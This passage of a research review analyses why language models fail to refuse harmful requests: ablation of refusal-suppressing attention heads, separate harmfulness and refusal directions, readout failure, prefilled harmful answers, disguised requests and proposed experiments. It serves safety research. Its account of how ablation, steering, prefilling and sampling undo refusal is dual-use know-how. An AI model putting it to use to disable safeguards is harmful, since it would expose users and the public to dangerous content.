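Even with a better way to classify responses, ablation could mislead because an attention head may have several functions. Middlebrooks, Zandbelt and colleagues (2020), in *Countermanding Perceptual Decision-Making*, found a similar overlap in monkeys that had to judge what they saw and sometimes cancel their response. Single neurons in the prefrontal cortex took part in both accumulating evidence and controlling the response. If a head helps both to follow instructions and to suppress refusal, removing it could reduce harmful answers only because the model becomes worse at following instructions.

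In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed heads whose output had a large projection on the refusal direction, which generally made models give more harmful answers. But as they removed more heads from Qwen-7B-Chat, it more often replied that it was sorry but not sure what the user meant. These replies made up 4% of responses with 100 heads removed, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. Huang and colleagues attribute them to uncertainty or incoherence, not to a recovery of safety.

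A keyword search for "I'm sorry" would count these responses as refusals, and so would the two-way count that Yin and colleagues used. Their results may not have this problem, because they removed far fewer heads when they generated answers. Reporting the third kind of response separately would make this easy to check.

A more precise ablation would remove only the part of a head's output that lies along the refusal direction. With r̂ as that direction scaled to length 1, it would replace the head's contribution Δh with

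Δh − (Δh·r̂)r̂

and leave everything else in place. If this increased refusal as much as removing the whole head did, the head's other functions would be an unlikely explanation. The direction would have to come from a comparison that separates refusal from compliance, or the one-axis problem would return. Researchers should also check whether the model still answers harmless requests properly.

The size of the intervention matters too. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that removing carefully selected attention heads reduced harmful compliance and mostly preserved behaviour on harmless requests. Scaling the output of important heads by 0.5, 1.5 or 2 instead had weak and inconsistent effects.

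If a head steadily suppresses refusal, halving its output should weaken the suppression and doubling it should strengthen it. The inconsistent results might mean that full removal disrupts the model in some other way. They could also arise because the answer changes only when one option overtakes the other. Suppose compliance leads refusal by 1 logit and the head contributes 1.5 to that lead. Removing the head puts refusal ahead by 0.5, but halving its output leaves compliance ahead by 0.25, so greedy decoding gives the same answer as before. Measuring the logits at several scalings of the head's output would show whether the lead changes steadily even when the answer does not.

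### Compensation and redundancy

Later components can compensate for a head's removal and hide part of its effect, which Yin and colleagues note as a limit of their method. For example, removing a suppression head might directly raise the refusal logit by 3, but later heads and MLPs might then lower it by 2, so the measured increase would be only 1.

Researchers could detect this by removing the head twice, first with the outputs of all later components held at their original values and then with those outputs free to change. In the example, the first removal would produce an increase of 3 and the second an increase of 1. The test should include MLPs as well as attention heads, because Son and colleagues found that late-layer MLPs also contribute to refusal signals, particularly to the part specific to "I don't know" refusals.

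Compensation of this kind doesn't explain away the increase in refusals after ablation, but it makes negative results harder to interpret. Refusal did not return in Qwen3-8B, for example, which might mean that the removed heads were not suppressing it, or that other components took over.

Redundancy causes a similar difficulty even if no other component adjusts after the ablation. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 1, and each of two heads contributes 1.5. Removing either head leaves 1.5, so the model still refuses, but removing both leaves 0, and it complies. Testing the heads one at a time would suggest that neither matters, so researchers need to compare the effect of removing several heads at once with the sum of their separate effects.

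Refusal may also be redundant across layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing each layer's own refusal direction prevents refusal just as well when layer 12 is skipped, even though layer 12 provides the most effective single direction. Intervening at layer 12 is therefore unnecessary, but this is weak evidence that other layers could produce refusal without layer 12, because the intervention at layer 13 can remove much of what layer 12 adds. A stronger test would block what each layer adds to refusal, one layer or group of layers at a time, while leaving the signal from earlier layers intact.

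Huang and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion about attention heads. In four chat models, removing a fairly small number of heads greatly weakened safety. In Llama-2, several of the same heads ranked among the most important for all 50 harmful requests they tested. However, they ranked heads by

|O·r|/‖r‖

where O is the head's output and r is the refusal direction. The absolute value treats a head that writes strongly against refusal in the same way as one that writes strongly in favour of it. The overall loss of safety suggests that heads supporting refusal dominated, but some of the heads they call safety-critical could be suppressing it. Keeping the sign would separate the two groups.

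The two findings may be compatible. A few heads could bring information about harm to the last token, and many later layers could then turn it into a refusal. Removing those heads would then have a large effect, while removing a single later layer's contribution would have little. To test this, researchers could remove the heads and restore the refusal signal at a later layer. If the model refused again, the heads would matter mainly as a source of information for later layers.

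Training also affects how many attention heads refusal depends on. Huang and colleagues randomly switched off heads during safety training, which forced the models to rely on more of them. Removing the most important heads afterwards did much less damage to safety. Researchers could usefully look for refusal suppression heads in a model trained this way. If removing a few suppression heads still increased refusal, suppression would probably act after the contributions of many heads had been combined. If refusal no longer increased, suppression might depend on the original model carrying its refusal signal through only a few heads.

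## Refusal failure as a failure of readout

In a readout failure, the model's refusal signal is present and stable, but the step that turns activations into output does not use it. The model might then answer a harmful request even though nothing has suppressed the signal.

A small calculation shows how this could happen at the last layer. If we ignore a final rescaling of the activation vector, the lead of "Sorry" over "Sure" is

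z(Sorry) − z(Sure) = (u_Sorry − u_Sure)·h

where h is the activation vector and each u is a learned vector that turns h into the logit of one token. Suppose h contains only two numbers, the first of which measures harmfulness, and u_Sorry − u_Sure is (0, 1). If h is (5, −1), the lead is −1 and greedy decoding picks "Sure". The lead would still be −1 if the first number were 50. A probe on that number could detect harm perfectly, yet the harm would have no effect on the choice. In a middle layer, this would not yet be a failure, because later layers could still move the information into the second number.

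Three different situations can look like a readout failure.

| Situation | What a probe finds | What would restore refusal |
|---|---|---|
| The model recognises harm but forms no refusal | Harmfulness | Adding a refusal signal, or strengthening the link from harmfulness to refusal |
| Refusal reaches the output only at certain tokens | Harmfulness or refusal, depending on the token | Giving the model such a token |
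| The probe reads something the model never uses | Information that merely accompanies harm | Nothing that acts through that information |

A model can contain information long before it makes much use of it. *Harmfulness directions in olmo* took harmfulness directions from different stages of training and used them to steer the finished assistant. Directions from late in pretraining, before the model had learned to be an assistant, had modest effects, while those from any later stage worked much better. Later training may have strengthened the link between harmfulness and refusal. It may also have changed the harmfulness direction itself, making the older version a poorer fit for the finished model.

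### Separate directions for harmfulness and refusal

Zhao and colleagues give the best-known evidence that a model can recognise harm without refusing in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*. They compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, which comes after the template tokens. Both tokens can draw on the full request. But when they removed the template tokens at the end, models refused far fewer harmful instructions, so refusal seemed to form at the template tokens.

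At each token, they located one cluster of activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and another for harmless instructions that it answered. They then checked which cluster was closer to the model's mistakes, meaning harmful instructions that it answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the instruction, each kind of mistake was closer to the cluster that matched its harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, activations instead clustered by whether the model went on to refuse or answer.

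Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the later clusters might still represent harmfulness if the model had misjudged these requests, so they turned to steering. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the instruction, and the refusal direction comes from the end of the prompt. Adding either one made models refuse harmless requests. To separate the two effects, they described what a user wanted and asked the models whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the permitted answers.

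For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model answered "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This contrast is weaker evidence than it seems, because "No" is also a refusal word, so steering towards refusal words would produce it even if the model had begun to represent the request as harmful.

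In a more informative example from their slides, the model answered "Certainly" when the question was about making a bomb, and steering along the refusal direction changed this to "No". A direction that represented harmfulness should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

In an online discussion, a reader objected that answering "No" to a question is not the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by directly eliciting words the model learned to use in refusals. If so, a high projection on it might mean that the model is likely to write those words, not that it has decided to withhold help. Repeating the test with neutral answers, such as "A" and "B", would show whether steering along this direction also affects the model's judgement of harm.

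The harmfulness signal often persists when refusal fails. Zhao and colleagues found that when models answered disguised harmful requests, the refusal signal was generally low, but the harmfulness signal remained high for some kinds of disguise. A classifier they built from the harmfulness clusters correctly classified 75% of the persuasively worded harmful requests that Qwen2 had failed to refuse, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety model. The harmfulness signal also remained largely unchanged after fine-tuning that taught models to accept harmful instructions. This fine-tuning must therefore have changed something other than the recognition of harm, probably the steps that follow it.

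These results suggest how the refusal cliff could be a readout failure. If the plateau reflects the model recognising harm, the refusal that should form at the closing template tokens could fail to form without anything suppressing it.

*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also separates recognizing harm from responding to it. The study pruned parts of a model to impair its ability to produce harmful content, but the model could still detect harmful requests and explain why they were harmful. Pruning could also impair refusal without impairing harmful generation, and vice versa. This makes it plausible that refusal can fail while recognition survives, though pruning can create separations that never occur in ordinary use.

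*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found that harmfulness was most distinct in the middle layers. The change that accompanied refusal was nearly unrelated to the harmfulness direction at every layer, with an absolute cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This change grew in size from 2.2 at layer 4 to 81.7 at layer 18, although activation vectors often grow with depth. When the study added the harmfulness direction once, at layer 10, the effect on refusal words disappeared before the output. Detecting harm in the middle layers was evidently not enough to produce a refusal in this model.

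A low cosine similarity does not prove that two directions work independently. Wollschläger and colleagues show that changing one direction can affect another even when the two are at right angles, because later layers can turn one into the other. Adding the harmfulness direction made Zhao and colleagues' models refuse, so harmfulness does normally affect whether those models refuse. A readout explanation therefore has to include a reason why it stops doing so for particular requests.

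### Training the two directions together

If models comply with harmful requests because recognising harm does not lead them to refuse, strengthening that link should reduce harmful compliance. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARC* on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They first measured how strongly three kinds of disguised request activated the harmfulness and refusal directions. In a late layer of the Llama model, one kind activated only the harmfulness direction, and another activated neither. The third activated the refusal direction but lowered harmfulness activation below its level for harmless requests.

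The last pattern doesn't fit well with the view that models comply because the refusal signal is weak, since the signal was active when the model complied. The pattern could reflect a readout failure, or the direction could be measuring something other than a commitment to refuse.

Chua and colleagues also measured activations averaged over the first 32 tokens of the response. For two of the three kinds, the harmfulness and refusal signals both became strongly active while the model wrote the harmful answer. They conclude that the model recognises what it is producing, but the refusal signal arrives too late to change the answer.

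The refusal part of this result is harder to interpret because of how they defined the directions. The harmfulness direction for responses runs from harmless answers to harmful ones, and the refusal direction runs from harmful answers to refusals. If harmless answers, harmful answers and refusals lay at 0, 1 and 2 along a single line, the two directions would be identical, and a harmful answer would have a higher refusal score than a harmless one just because it is harmful. Qwen came fairly close to this, with a cosine similarity of 0.69 between the two directions at layer 27, compared with 0.27 in Llama.

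Harmfulness and refusal separate more cleanly in some models and layers than in others. In Llama, the two directions from the prompt were closely aligned around layer 12 and separated only in later layers. Their separation in the prompt also varied across five model families.

Token position also affects the comparison. In layer 12 of Qwen, the harmfulness direction from the prompt had a cosine similarity of only 0.19 with the harmfulness direction from the response, although both should represent harm. Measuring harmfulness and refusal at different tokens may likewise explain some of the low similarity that Zhao and colleagues found between them.

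Chua and colleagues then fine-tuned the models so that harmful requests would activate both directions. For each harmful prompt, the added training penalty is

L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities of the activations with the two directions, and m is the target. If m is 0.5, p_harm is 0.6 and p_ref is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, all of it from refusal. Harmless prompts have the opposite penalty, which discourages either direction from becoming active. Similar penalties apply to responses. Further terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original.

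The table shows average harmful compliance over four kinds of disguised request and the share of safe XSTest requests that the models refused. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same examples as HARC. RepBend is an earlier method that also changes a model's activations.

| Training | Llama, harmful compliance | Llama, safe requests refused | Qwen, harmful compliance | Qwen, safe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
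| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.7% | 23.9% | 25.7% | 33.9% |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | 1.9% | 100% |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | 13.3% | 2.6% |

HARC greatly reduced harmful compliance without making the models refuse more of these safe requests. Few of the interventions in earlier sections achieved this. On CoCoNot, another test of unnecessary refusal, the refusal rate rose slightly in Llama, from 7.4% to 8.1%, and fell in Qwen, from 9.4% to 4.2%. General abilities hardly changed. The method also worked in the 70-billion-parameter Llama, where compliance fell below 1% for three of the four kinds of request.

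The exception was the kind of request for which neither direction was active in the prompt. Compliance fell only from 35.0% to 29.0% in Llama and from 41.7% to 34.0% in Qwen. Chua and colleagues explain that their method amplifies an existing harm signal and has little to amplify in these prompts. This fits a readout explanation of the other cases, because a better readout can't help when the information is missing.

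The success of HARC is weaker evidence about why the original models failed. The penalty raises harmfulness and refusal separately, without making refusal depend on harmfulness. In the example above, raising p_harm from 0.6 to 0.9 would leave the penalty at 0.4. The trained models might therefore recognise harmful requests better, or activate refusal by some new route. One could test this by adding the same amount of the harmfulness direction before and after training and checking whether it increases refusal more afterwards.

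The comparison with ordinary fine-tuning does not isolate the effect of the link either, because HARC also had the term that preserves answers to harmless requests. That term alone could explain why HARC caused fewer unnecessary refusals.

### Recovering refusal in the middle of an answer

Models seem to recognise harm while writing a harmful answer but rarely stop. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025), in *Any-Depth Alignment*, started models partway through harmful answers and let them continue. On AdvBench, refusal rates fell from nearly 100% to below 10% after 25 tokens of such an answer. They then inserted the assistant header, the template tokens that normally mark the start of the model's turn, into the middle of the answer.

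In one method, they let the model write up to 20 more tokens after the header and checked whether a refusal appeared. In the other, they applied a probe to the activations at the header, without generating any text. Across several model families, the probe distinguished harmful from harmless answers with over 99.5% accuracy on validation examples. A probe on the last ordinary token of the answer did consistently worse.

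The next table shows results for Gemma-2-9B after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, on two sets of requests. In the third row, the model was asked whether its answer so far was harmful.

| Method | AdvBench | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.4% refused | 0.0% refused |
| Header inserted | 90.8% refused | 85.0% refused |
| Question about harm | 99.2% flagged | 95.0% flagged |
| Probe at the header | 100% flagged | 100% flagged |

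Inserting the header also worked on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model Anthropic released in 2025. After 100 tokens of a harmful answer, the model refused less than 25% of the time, but the header raised the refusal rate to over 95%, even after 500 tokens.

With regular header checks, a refusal appeared in 6.2% of Gemma-2-9B's answers to safe XSTest requests. The recovered refusals therefore depended on the content rather than on a general bias towards refusal.

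The probe could have scored well by recognising the style of the model that wrote its harmful training examples. Those examples came from a GPT model that Zhang and colleagues had fine-tuned to comply, while the harmless ones came from two other collections of conversations. The harmful answers in the 500-token test came from the same GPT model, so that test doesn't rule this out.

Another test is more convincing because the models wrote the harmful answers themselves, in response to disguised requests. Checking the answers with the probe reduced harmful compliance in Gemma-2-9B from over 50% to 2%. Style alone is unlikely to explain that result, though the checks ran every 25 tokens, so each answer had many chances to trigger the probe.

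R1-Qwen-7B, one of the models with a refusal cliff, is a particularly clear example of a model that represents harmfulness but often doesn't use it. The probe still flagged nearly all harmful answers, but inserting the header restored refusal less reliably than in better-aligned models. The model therefore often failed to act on information about harmfulness that was available at a token where refusals normally begin. It may never have learned a strong link between harmfulness and refusal, in which case there was no suppressed refusal to restore.

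### Does the header reveal a decision or create one?

Zhang and colleagues describe the header as unlocking a safety judgement that the model already holds. Alternatively, the header may prompt a new decision. In training, a header comes before every answer, and the model learned to choose between refusing and complying at that point. "I'm sorry" is a normal way to begin after a header but is very unlikely in the middle of a sentence.

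Some of their own results favour this alternative. They tracked several internal features associated with refusal while a Gemma-2 model gave a harmful answer. The features were almost inactive throughout the answer and became active at the inserted header. If the model had already formed a refusal, some of these features should probably have been active earlier. The evidence comes from only one prompt, and the tool that identified the features came from the base version of the model, not the chat version.

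The question about harm supports the same conclusion. It worked slightly better than the header on Gemma-2-9B, but it clearly prompts a new judgement, so a correct answer does not show that the model had been judging its own text all along.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) reports a control experiment on small open models that had already begun a compliant answer. Replacing the activation at the start of the response with the average activation from harmful prompts restored refusal in 100% of cases, but so did using the average from harmless prompts. Kwon concludes that the intervention simply breaks the continuation and lets the model fall back on refusing. Restoring refusal is therefore not enough to show that a hidden refusal signal was already present.

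Kwon also found that harmfulness can partly affect an answer already under way. Adding the harmfulness direction to the response activations of Qwen2.5-1.5B restored refusal in 48% of cases, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. In a separate test of timing, adding it to the first half of the response restored refusal in 42% of cases, but adding it to the second half did so in only 6%, even at double strength. The link from harmfulness to refusal seems to work early in a response and then fade.

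A base model without safety training depended on the compliant opening in a similar way. When Kwon blocked attention from the early response to that opening, the share of harmful continuations fell from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. Much of the failure may therefore come from a general tendency to continue text consistently, which would not require a component that suppresses refusal.

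The model probably forms a new decision at the header, using information that is at least partly present already. The header can draw on the earlier text only through attention, so the information needed to judge harm must be available there. That information might not yet amount to a judgement, just as the last word of a question can be readable before the model has computed the question's meaning. The probe performs better at the header than at ordinary tokens, which suggests that the header gathers and combines this information.

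The header results are therefore better evidence that refusal forms only at certain tokens than that a finished refusal goes unread. The effect of position on the learned safety token in *First Token Matters* is also consistent with this. Blocking attention from the header to either the original request or the harmful answer would help show which one the new decision depends on.

### Sensitivity and criterion

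A model can refuse much less often even though it keeps all its information about harm and still uses it. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as hearing a faint tone in noise, explains how. It separates sensitivity (how well the internal evidence distinguishes two kinds of case) from the criterion (how much evidence a person needs before saying yes).

Suppose that a model's internal evidence of harm follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. The sensitivity, d′, is the distance between the means in standard deviations, here 2. The model refuses when the evidence exceeds the criterion c, so

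P(refusal of a harmful request) = Φ(1 − c)

P(refusal of a harmless request) = Φ(−1 − c)

| Criterion | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 16% | 2 |
| 1 | 50% | 2.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 16% | 0.1% | 2 |

Moving the criterion from 0 to 2 reduces refusals of harmful requests from 84% to 16% without changing either distribution. A probe would therefore distinguish harmful from harmless requests equally well in every row. If a model complies with harmful requests even though a probe identifies them accurately, its readout may be working normally but require more evidence before refusing.

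In a complete readout failure, the choice would not depend on the evidence at all. The model might then refuse 16% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. A probe on the internal evidence would still find a d′ of 2, but the d′ calculated from behaviour would be 0. We can estimate the behavioural values from the two refusal rates:

d′ = z(harmful refusal rate) − z(harmless refusal rate)

c = −½ [z(harmful refusal rate) + z(harmless refusal rate)]

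where z is the inverse of Φ. Harmless requests are thus essential for telling a raised criterion from a broken readout.

These formulas allow a rough comparison of the safety methods if we count every response other than harmful compliance as a refusal. When Ri and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on STAR-1, the behavioural d′ changed little, from 0.4 to 0.3, while the criterion fell from 1.3 to about −0.1. By this measure, the model became more willing to refuse but no better at choosing what to refuse.

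HARC, by contrast, raised d′ from 1.4 to 3.1 in Llama and from 1.0 to 3.1 in Qwen, when d′ is calculated with its XSTest refusal rates. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples raised it only to 1.7 and 1.1. RepBend produced less harmful compliance than HARC in Llama, but d′ fell to 0.3 because the model refused nearly everything. HARC therefore made the models better at refusing selectively, which a change of criterion alone would not do. But the harmful requests were disguised and the XSTest requests were not, so the d′ values partly depend on how the two sets differ.

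To compare internal with behavioural sensitivity, we need to measure both on the same requests. For normal distributions with equal spread, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2). Kwon's probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when it separated plainly harmful requests from ordinary instructions, which corresponds to a d′ of about 3.8. On XSTest, where safe and unsafe requests can look alike, the AUROC was 0.79 and d′ was about 1.1. If we compared the d′ of 3.8 with a model's behaviour on difficult requests, we would find a large gap and might wrongly attribute it to the readout.

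Kwon's results also suggest that models still use some harm information when the criterion is unfavourable. With a strong compliant opening, nearly every request got a harmful answer, so the harmfulness score could not predict the outcome. With a weaker opening, the model refused 41 of 70 requests, and the score predicted which requests it would refuse with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.72. A completely disconnected readout would give about 0.5, so harm information seems more likely to have a weak influence that a strong opening can outweigh. However, the sample is small, and other differences between the requests may contribute.

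When refusal rates are close to 0% for both harmful and harmless requests, behaviour doesn't show whether the model has a very high criterion for refusing or zero sensitivity to harmfulness. The logits would be more useful. If the logits of refusal words, relative to those of compliance words, were still higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, information about harmfulness would be affecting the output, but not enough to change the answer.

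Requests graded by harm would also help, because a higher criterion would shift the rise in refusals towards more harmful requests, while a loss of sensitivity would make the rise less steep. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (2026) built 300 such requests at five levels, from clearly safe to clearly harmful. It asked models to rate each request's harm and predict whether they would refuse it, then presented the request again in a fresh conversation. A high harm rating followed by compliance would show that the model can recognise the harm when asked, but not that it did so while answering.

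## Experiments that would separate the three explanations

Race, inhibition and readout can each explain why a model answers a request that a probe had marked for refusal. They predict different results when researchers change the timing of a refusal signal, its strength, or the responses it competes with. Researchers can make all of these changes in open models by editing the text or the activations and rerunning the same request. The five experiments below are proposals, although existing results already cover parts of them.

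In all of these experiments, researchers should judge the whole response, because a model that starts to refuse doesn't always finish refusing. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, Tian et al. (2026) steered the activations of a coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. In one intermediate range, 9 of 10 requests got a response that began as a refusal and went on to harmful content. Researchers should also repeat every manipulation on harmless requests, because a refusal signal can drop at the start of the reasoning even when there is nothing to refuse, as Yang and colleagues found in R1-Llama-8B.

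### Refusal under sampling noise

Refusal sometimes fails by chance during sampling, and the experiments need to allow for this. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues measured how often this happens. They gave seven open models 2,650 requests, about half of which a model should refuse. For each request, they took the greedy response and ten random samples at each of three temperatures. None of the models wrote out reasoning first, and three safety classifiers voted on whether each response was a refusal.

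When the greedy response was a refusal, the models still refused 91.9% of the time, on average, at a temperature of 2. But between 14.5% and 38.2% of these requests, depending on the model, got a coherent non-refusal at least once in ten samples. This range may be too low, because in a check of 50 responses, the classifiers disagreed with most of the human raters on five and had labeled all five as refusals.

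The failures cluster in certain requests, so an average failure rate doesn't show how widely the risk varies between them. For Qwen2.5-7B at a temperature of 2, 6.2% of the samples for refused harmful requests were coherent non-refusals. If every request had that same risk per sample, about 47% of requests would fail at least once in ten samples. The measured share was 25%, for a slightly larger set of requests.

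Temperature acts only on the final scores, after the last layer. If refusal leads compliance by λ logits and nothing else is possible,

P(refusal) = 1/(1 + e^(−λ/T))

where T is the temperature. A lead of 4 gives 98% refusal at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 2. The next table estimates λ from the results at a temperature of 1 and uses it to predict the other two. It covers JailbreakBench requests that the model refused under greedy decoding.

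| Model | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 | Temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, observed | 99.7% | 98.6% | 92.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, predicted | – | 98.0% | 94.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, observed | 96.8% | 94.2% | 93.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, predicted | – | 90.7% | 84.7% |

The formula comes fairly close for Llama but predicts far too many failures for Qwen. Clustering probably explains part of the gap. When refusal and compliance are nearly tied, the odds stay near even at any temperature, and when refusal leads by a wide margin, the model nearly always refuses. Qwen's sampling settings also limit each choice to the 20 most likely tokens, which may exclude many ways of starting an answer.

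A harmful answer can result from an unlucky token even if there is no race across the layers and inhibition and readout both work normally.

The wording of a refusal also varies much more than whether the model refuses. When the temperature rose from 1 to 2, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's responses that opened with a standard refusal phrase fell from 72.5% to 47.3%. Coherent non-refusals rose only from 4.3% to 6.2%, because most of the responses that lost the phrase still refused in other words. Tracking only "sorry" against "sure" would therefore misclassify much of this change in wording as a failure to refuse.

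The first few tokens still matter a lot. Howard and colleagues tested SafeDecoding, an existing method in which a second, safety-trained model helps choose the first two tokens. At a temperature of 2, it preserved 99.7% of Llama's refusals on JailbreakBench, compared with 92.0% under ordinary sampling. But Llama also answered only 34% of harmless JailbreakBench requests, down from 88%, so the method may achieve much of its gain by making Llama more likely to refuse any request. A cleaner test would use the model's own greedy choice for the first two tokens and sample the rest.

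### A delayed cue

A user asks a model to draft a letter closing a bank account. Partway through the draft, the researcher inserts a note saying that the account belongs to someone else, who has not agreed to close it. This lets the researcher control when a routine task becomes help with fraud.

The note could arrive after 0, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256 tokens of the answer. The text before it should come from the model's own response to the original request, so it is identical in every condition. The note would either state the problem as a fact (the strong version) or raise it as a suspicion (the weak version). A control note of the same length would confirm that the account belongs to the user, to test whether any interruption makes the model stop. This control is like the signals that participants had to ignore in Verbruggen and Logan's experiments.

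The researcher would also vary whether an assistant header follows the note, since a header can restore refusal by itself. The main measurement is the share of responses in which the model stops helping, plotted against the delay. The researcher would also record how many tokens the model takes to stop and whether it leaves out details, because weak inhibition might make an answer less detailed without ending it.

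For example, suppose the model commits to finishing the letter after 100 tokens on average, with a standard deviation of 40. Refusal takes 30 tokens to develop after the weak note and 10 after the strong one. In a race,

P(refusal) = Φ((100 − D − S)/40)

where D is the delay and S is the time refusal needs. The table compares this with a model in which refusal never starts on 20% of trials, and with one that reads its refusal signal only at a header. In the readout columns, the model refuses 80% of the time if a header follows the note and 5% if not.

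| Delay in tokens | Race, weak note | Race, strong note | Weak note, 20% trigger failures | Readout, no added header | Readout, added header |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96% | 99% | 77% | 80% | 80% |
| 50 | 69% | 84% | 55% | 5% | 80% |
| 100 | 23% | 40% | 18% | 5% | 80% |

In the race, the strong note moves the whole curve 20 tokens to the right, so it works as well at a delay of 100 as the weak note does at 80. This is a more specific prediction than saying that a stronger note causes more refusals. Trigger failures leave a floor of failures even at zero delay. In the readout model, the delay stops mattering once the answer has begun, and only the header makes a difference. (At zero delay, the normal header at the start of the answer follows the note.)

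The zero-delay condition needs many trials, because trigger failures may be rare. Verbruggen and colleagues recommend reporting zero-delay trials separately and excluding them from estimates of stopping time, partly because stopping may work somewhat differently when both signals arrive together. The same caution applies to a language model that reads the note before starting its answer.

A minimum rate of failures that persists does not by itself establish trigger failure. The model might not have understood the note, or it might have recognised the harm without forming a refusal, which is also one version of the readout explanation. A harmfulness probe can identify cases where the model missed the harm. In the remaining cases, "trigger failure" and "harm not linked to refusal" may describe the same event, unless the failures depend on which token follows the note.

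Ordinary responses contain too few late refusals to replace this experiment. Howard and colleagues examined the greedy refusals that their prefix check had missed and found only 31 that began by complying, out of 8,512 greedy refusals. In 29 of the 31, the model declined before giving any of the requested content. But they cut responses off at 128 tokens, so they could not have seen any refusal that came later.

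### Separate probes for refusal and compliance

The usual refusal probe cannot distinguish weaker refusal from stronger compliance, and it may detect harmful subject matter instead of either. A better training set would contain equally harmful requests, some refused and some complied with. One way to build it is to sample several responses to the same request and compare those that refuse with those that comply. This works only at tokens after the responses diverge, because the activation at the last token of the prompt is identical in every sample.

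Suitable examples are easy to find, since about 500 requests that Gemma-4-E4B refused under greedy decoding also produced at least one coherent non-refusal at a temperature of 2. To test the end of the prompt, researchers could use different requests. Among 2,000 WildJailbreak test requests, half harmful and half harmless, the smaller Gemma-4-E2B failed to refuse 178 harmful ones and failed to answer 147 harmless ones. Balancing these with harmful requests it refused and harmless ones it answered would make harmfulness a poor predictor of whether the model refuses.

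The probes should score refusal and compliance separately, each against a neutral response. Researchers should train them at every position they plan to measure and test them on requests and refusal phrases that were not in the training data.

The wording matters because a refusal signal can weaken while the model still refuses. Howard and colleagues tracked an internal feature of Qwen2.5-7B active during refusals. The feature was active at 56% of the first four tokens when a sample repeated the opening of the greedy refusal, but at only 26% when the sample opened with a different recognised refusal phrase. A probe fitted to the model's usual refusal phrase could therefore show a collapse in refusal when only the wording had changed.

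If refusal loses a race, the compliance score should rise further in failures than in successful refusals, while the refusal score follows about the same course in both. If something inhibits refusal, the refusal score should fall in failures before the outcome is settled. If refusal inhibits compliance too weakly, the compliance score should dip after the refusal score rises, then recover. If the readout fails, the refusal score should stay as high as in successful refusals, and increasing it should barely change the output logits.

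Some recent measurements favour readout at particular tokens over a slow build-up during reasoning. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) studied six Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models and measured harm detection separately from "refusal writing", which is how much each layer's updates push towards refusal. A probe detected harmfulness above chance at every position, though less well during the reasoning. Refusal writing by the MLPs was weak a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, then jumped at the start of the answer. Refusal writing by attention showed no comparable increase.

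A race could still take place in the written reasoning, where arguments for refusing accumulate as text until the MLPs act on them. The most important comparison is between harmful requests that the model refuses and those it complies with. If the jump is just as large when the model complies, something after it must fail, but if there is no jump, refusal probably never formed at the point where it normally would.

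### Restoring the refusal signal

A third experiment would restore refusal at successive layers and tokens to find the point after which doing so no longer prevents compliance. Researchers would take a response that ends in compliance, set its refusal score to the level seen in a successful refusal, and let the model continue, changing only a few layers and a short span of tokens at a time. They would keep the text before those tokens fixed so that an early intervention could not work simply by rewriting the reasoning.

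To cover several ways of breaking a response, the controls need to include a random direction of the same size and an activation from a harmless request, which Kwon found could also restore refusal. Testing harmless requests would show whether the model has become more likely to refuse in general.

Lepori and colleagues selected conditions in which the model was right about half the time, so an intervention could either raise or lower its accuracy. Researchers could likewise use requests that a model refuses in about half of its samples. They could then remove refusal from samples in which the model refused, as well as restore it in those in which the model complied.

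If refusal loses a race with compliance, restoring it should get harder as compliance builds up, and should stop working once the model has committed to complying. If a component suppresses refusal, restoring it later can work better. Suppose a component at layer 20 reduces the refusal signal to a tenth of its size. Adding 3 units of the signal at layer 15 leaves 0.3 after layer 20, but adding them at layer 22 leaves all 3. If restoring refusal suddenly worked better just after a particular layer, that would be good evidence for suppression, especially if removing a component at that layer also restored refusal.

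A readout explanation predicts that whether restoring refusal works depends on the kind of token where it is restored. Restoring it at a header might work even late in the response, while a similar change mid-sentence might do nothing even near the beginning.

Success at the last layers would be hard to interpret, because an intervention there can simply force the model to write a refusal word. In Qwen2.5-7B, the logit lens ranked "sorry" first only at layer 22 or 23 of 28. The experiment should include layers well before layer 22, limit the intervention to sizes that occur naturally, and check that the refusal lasts.

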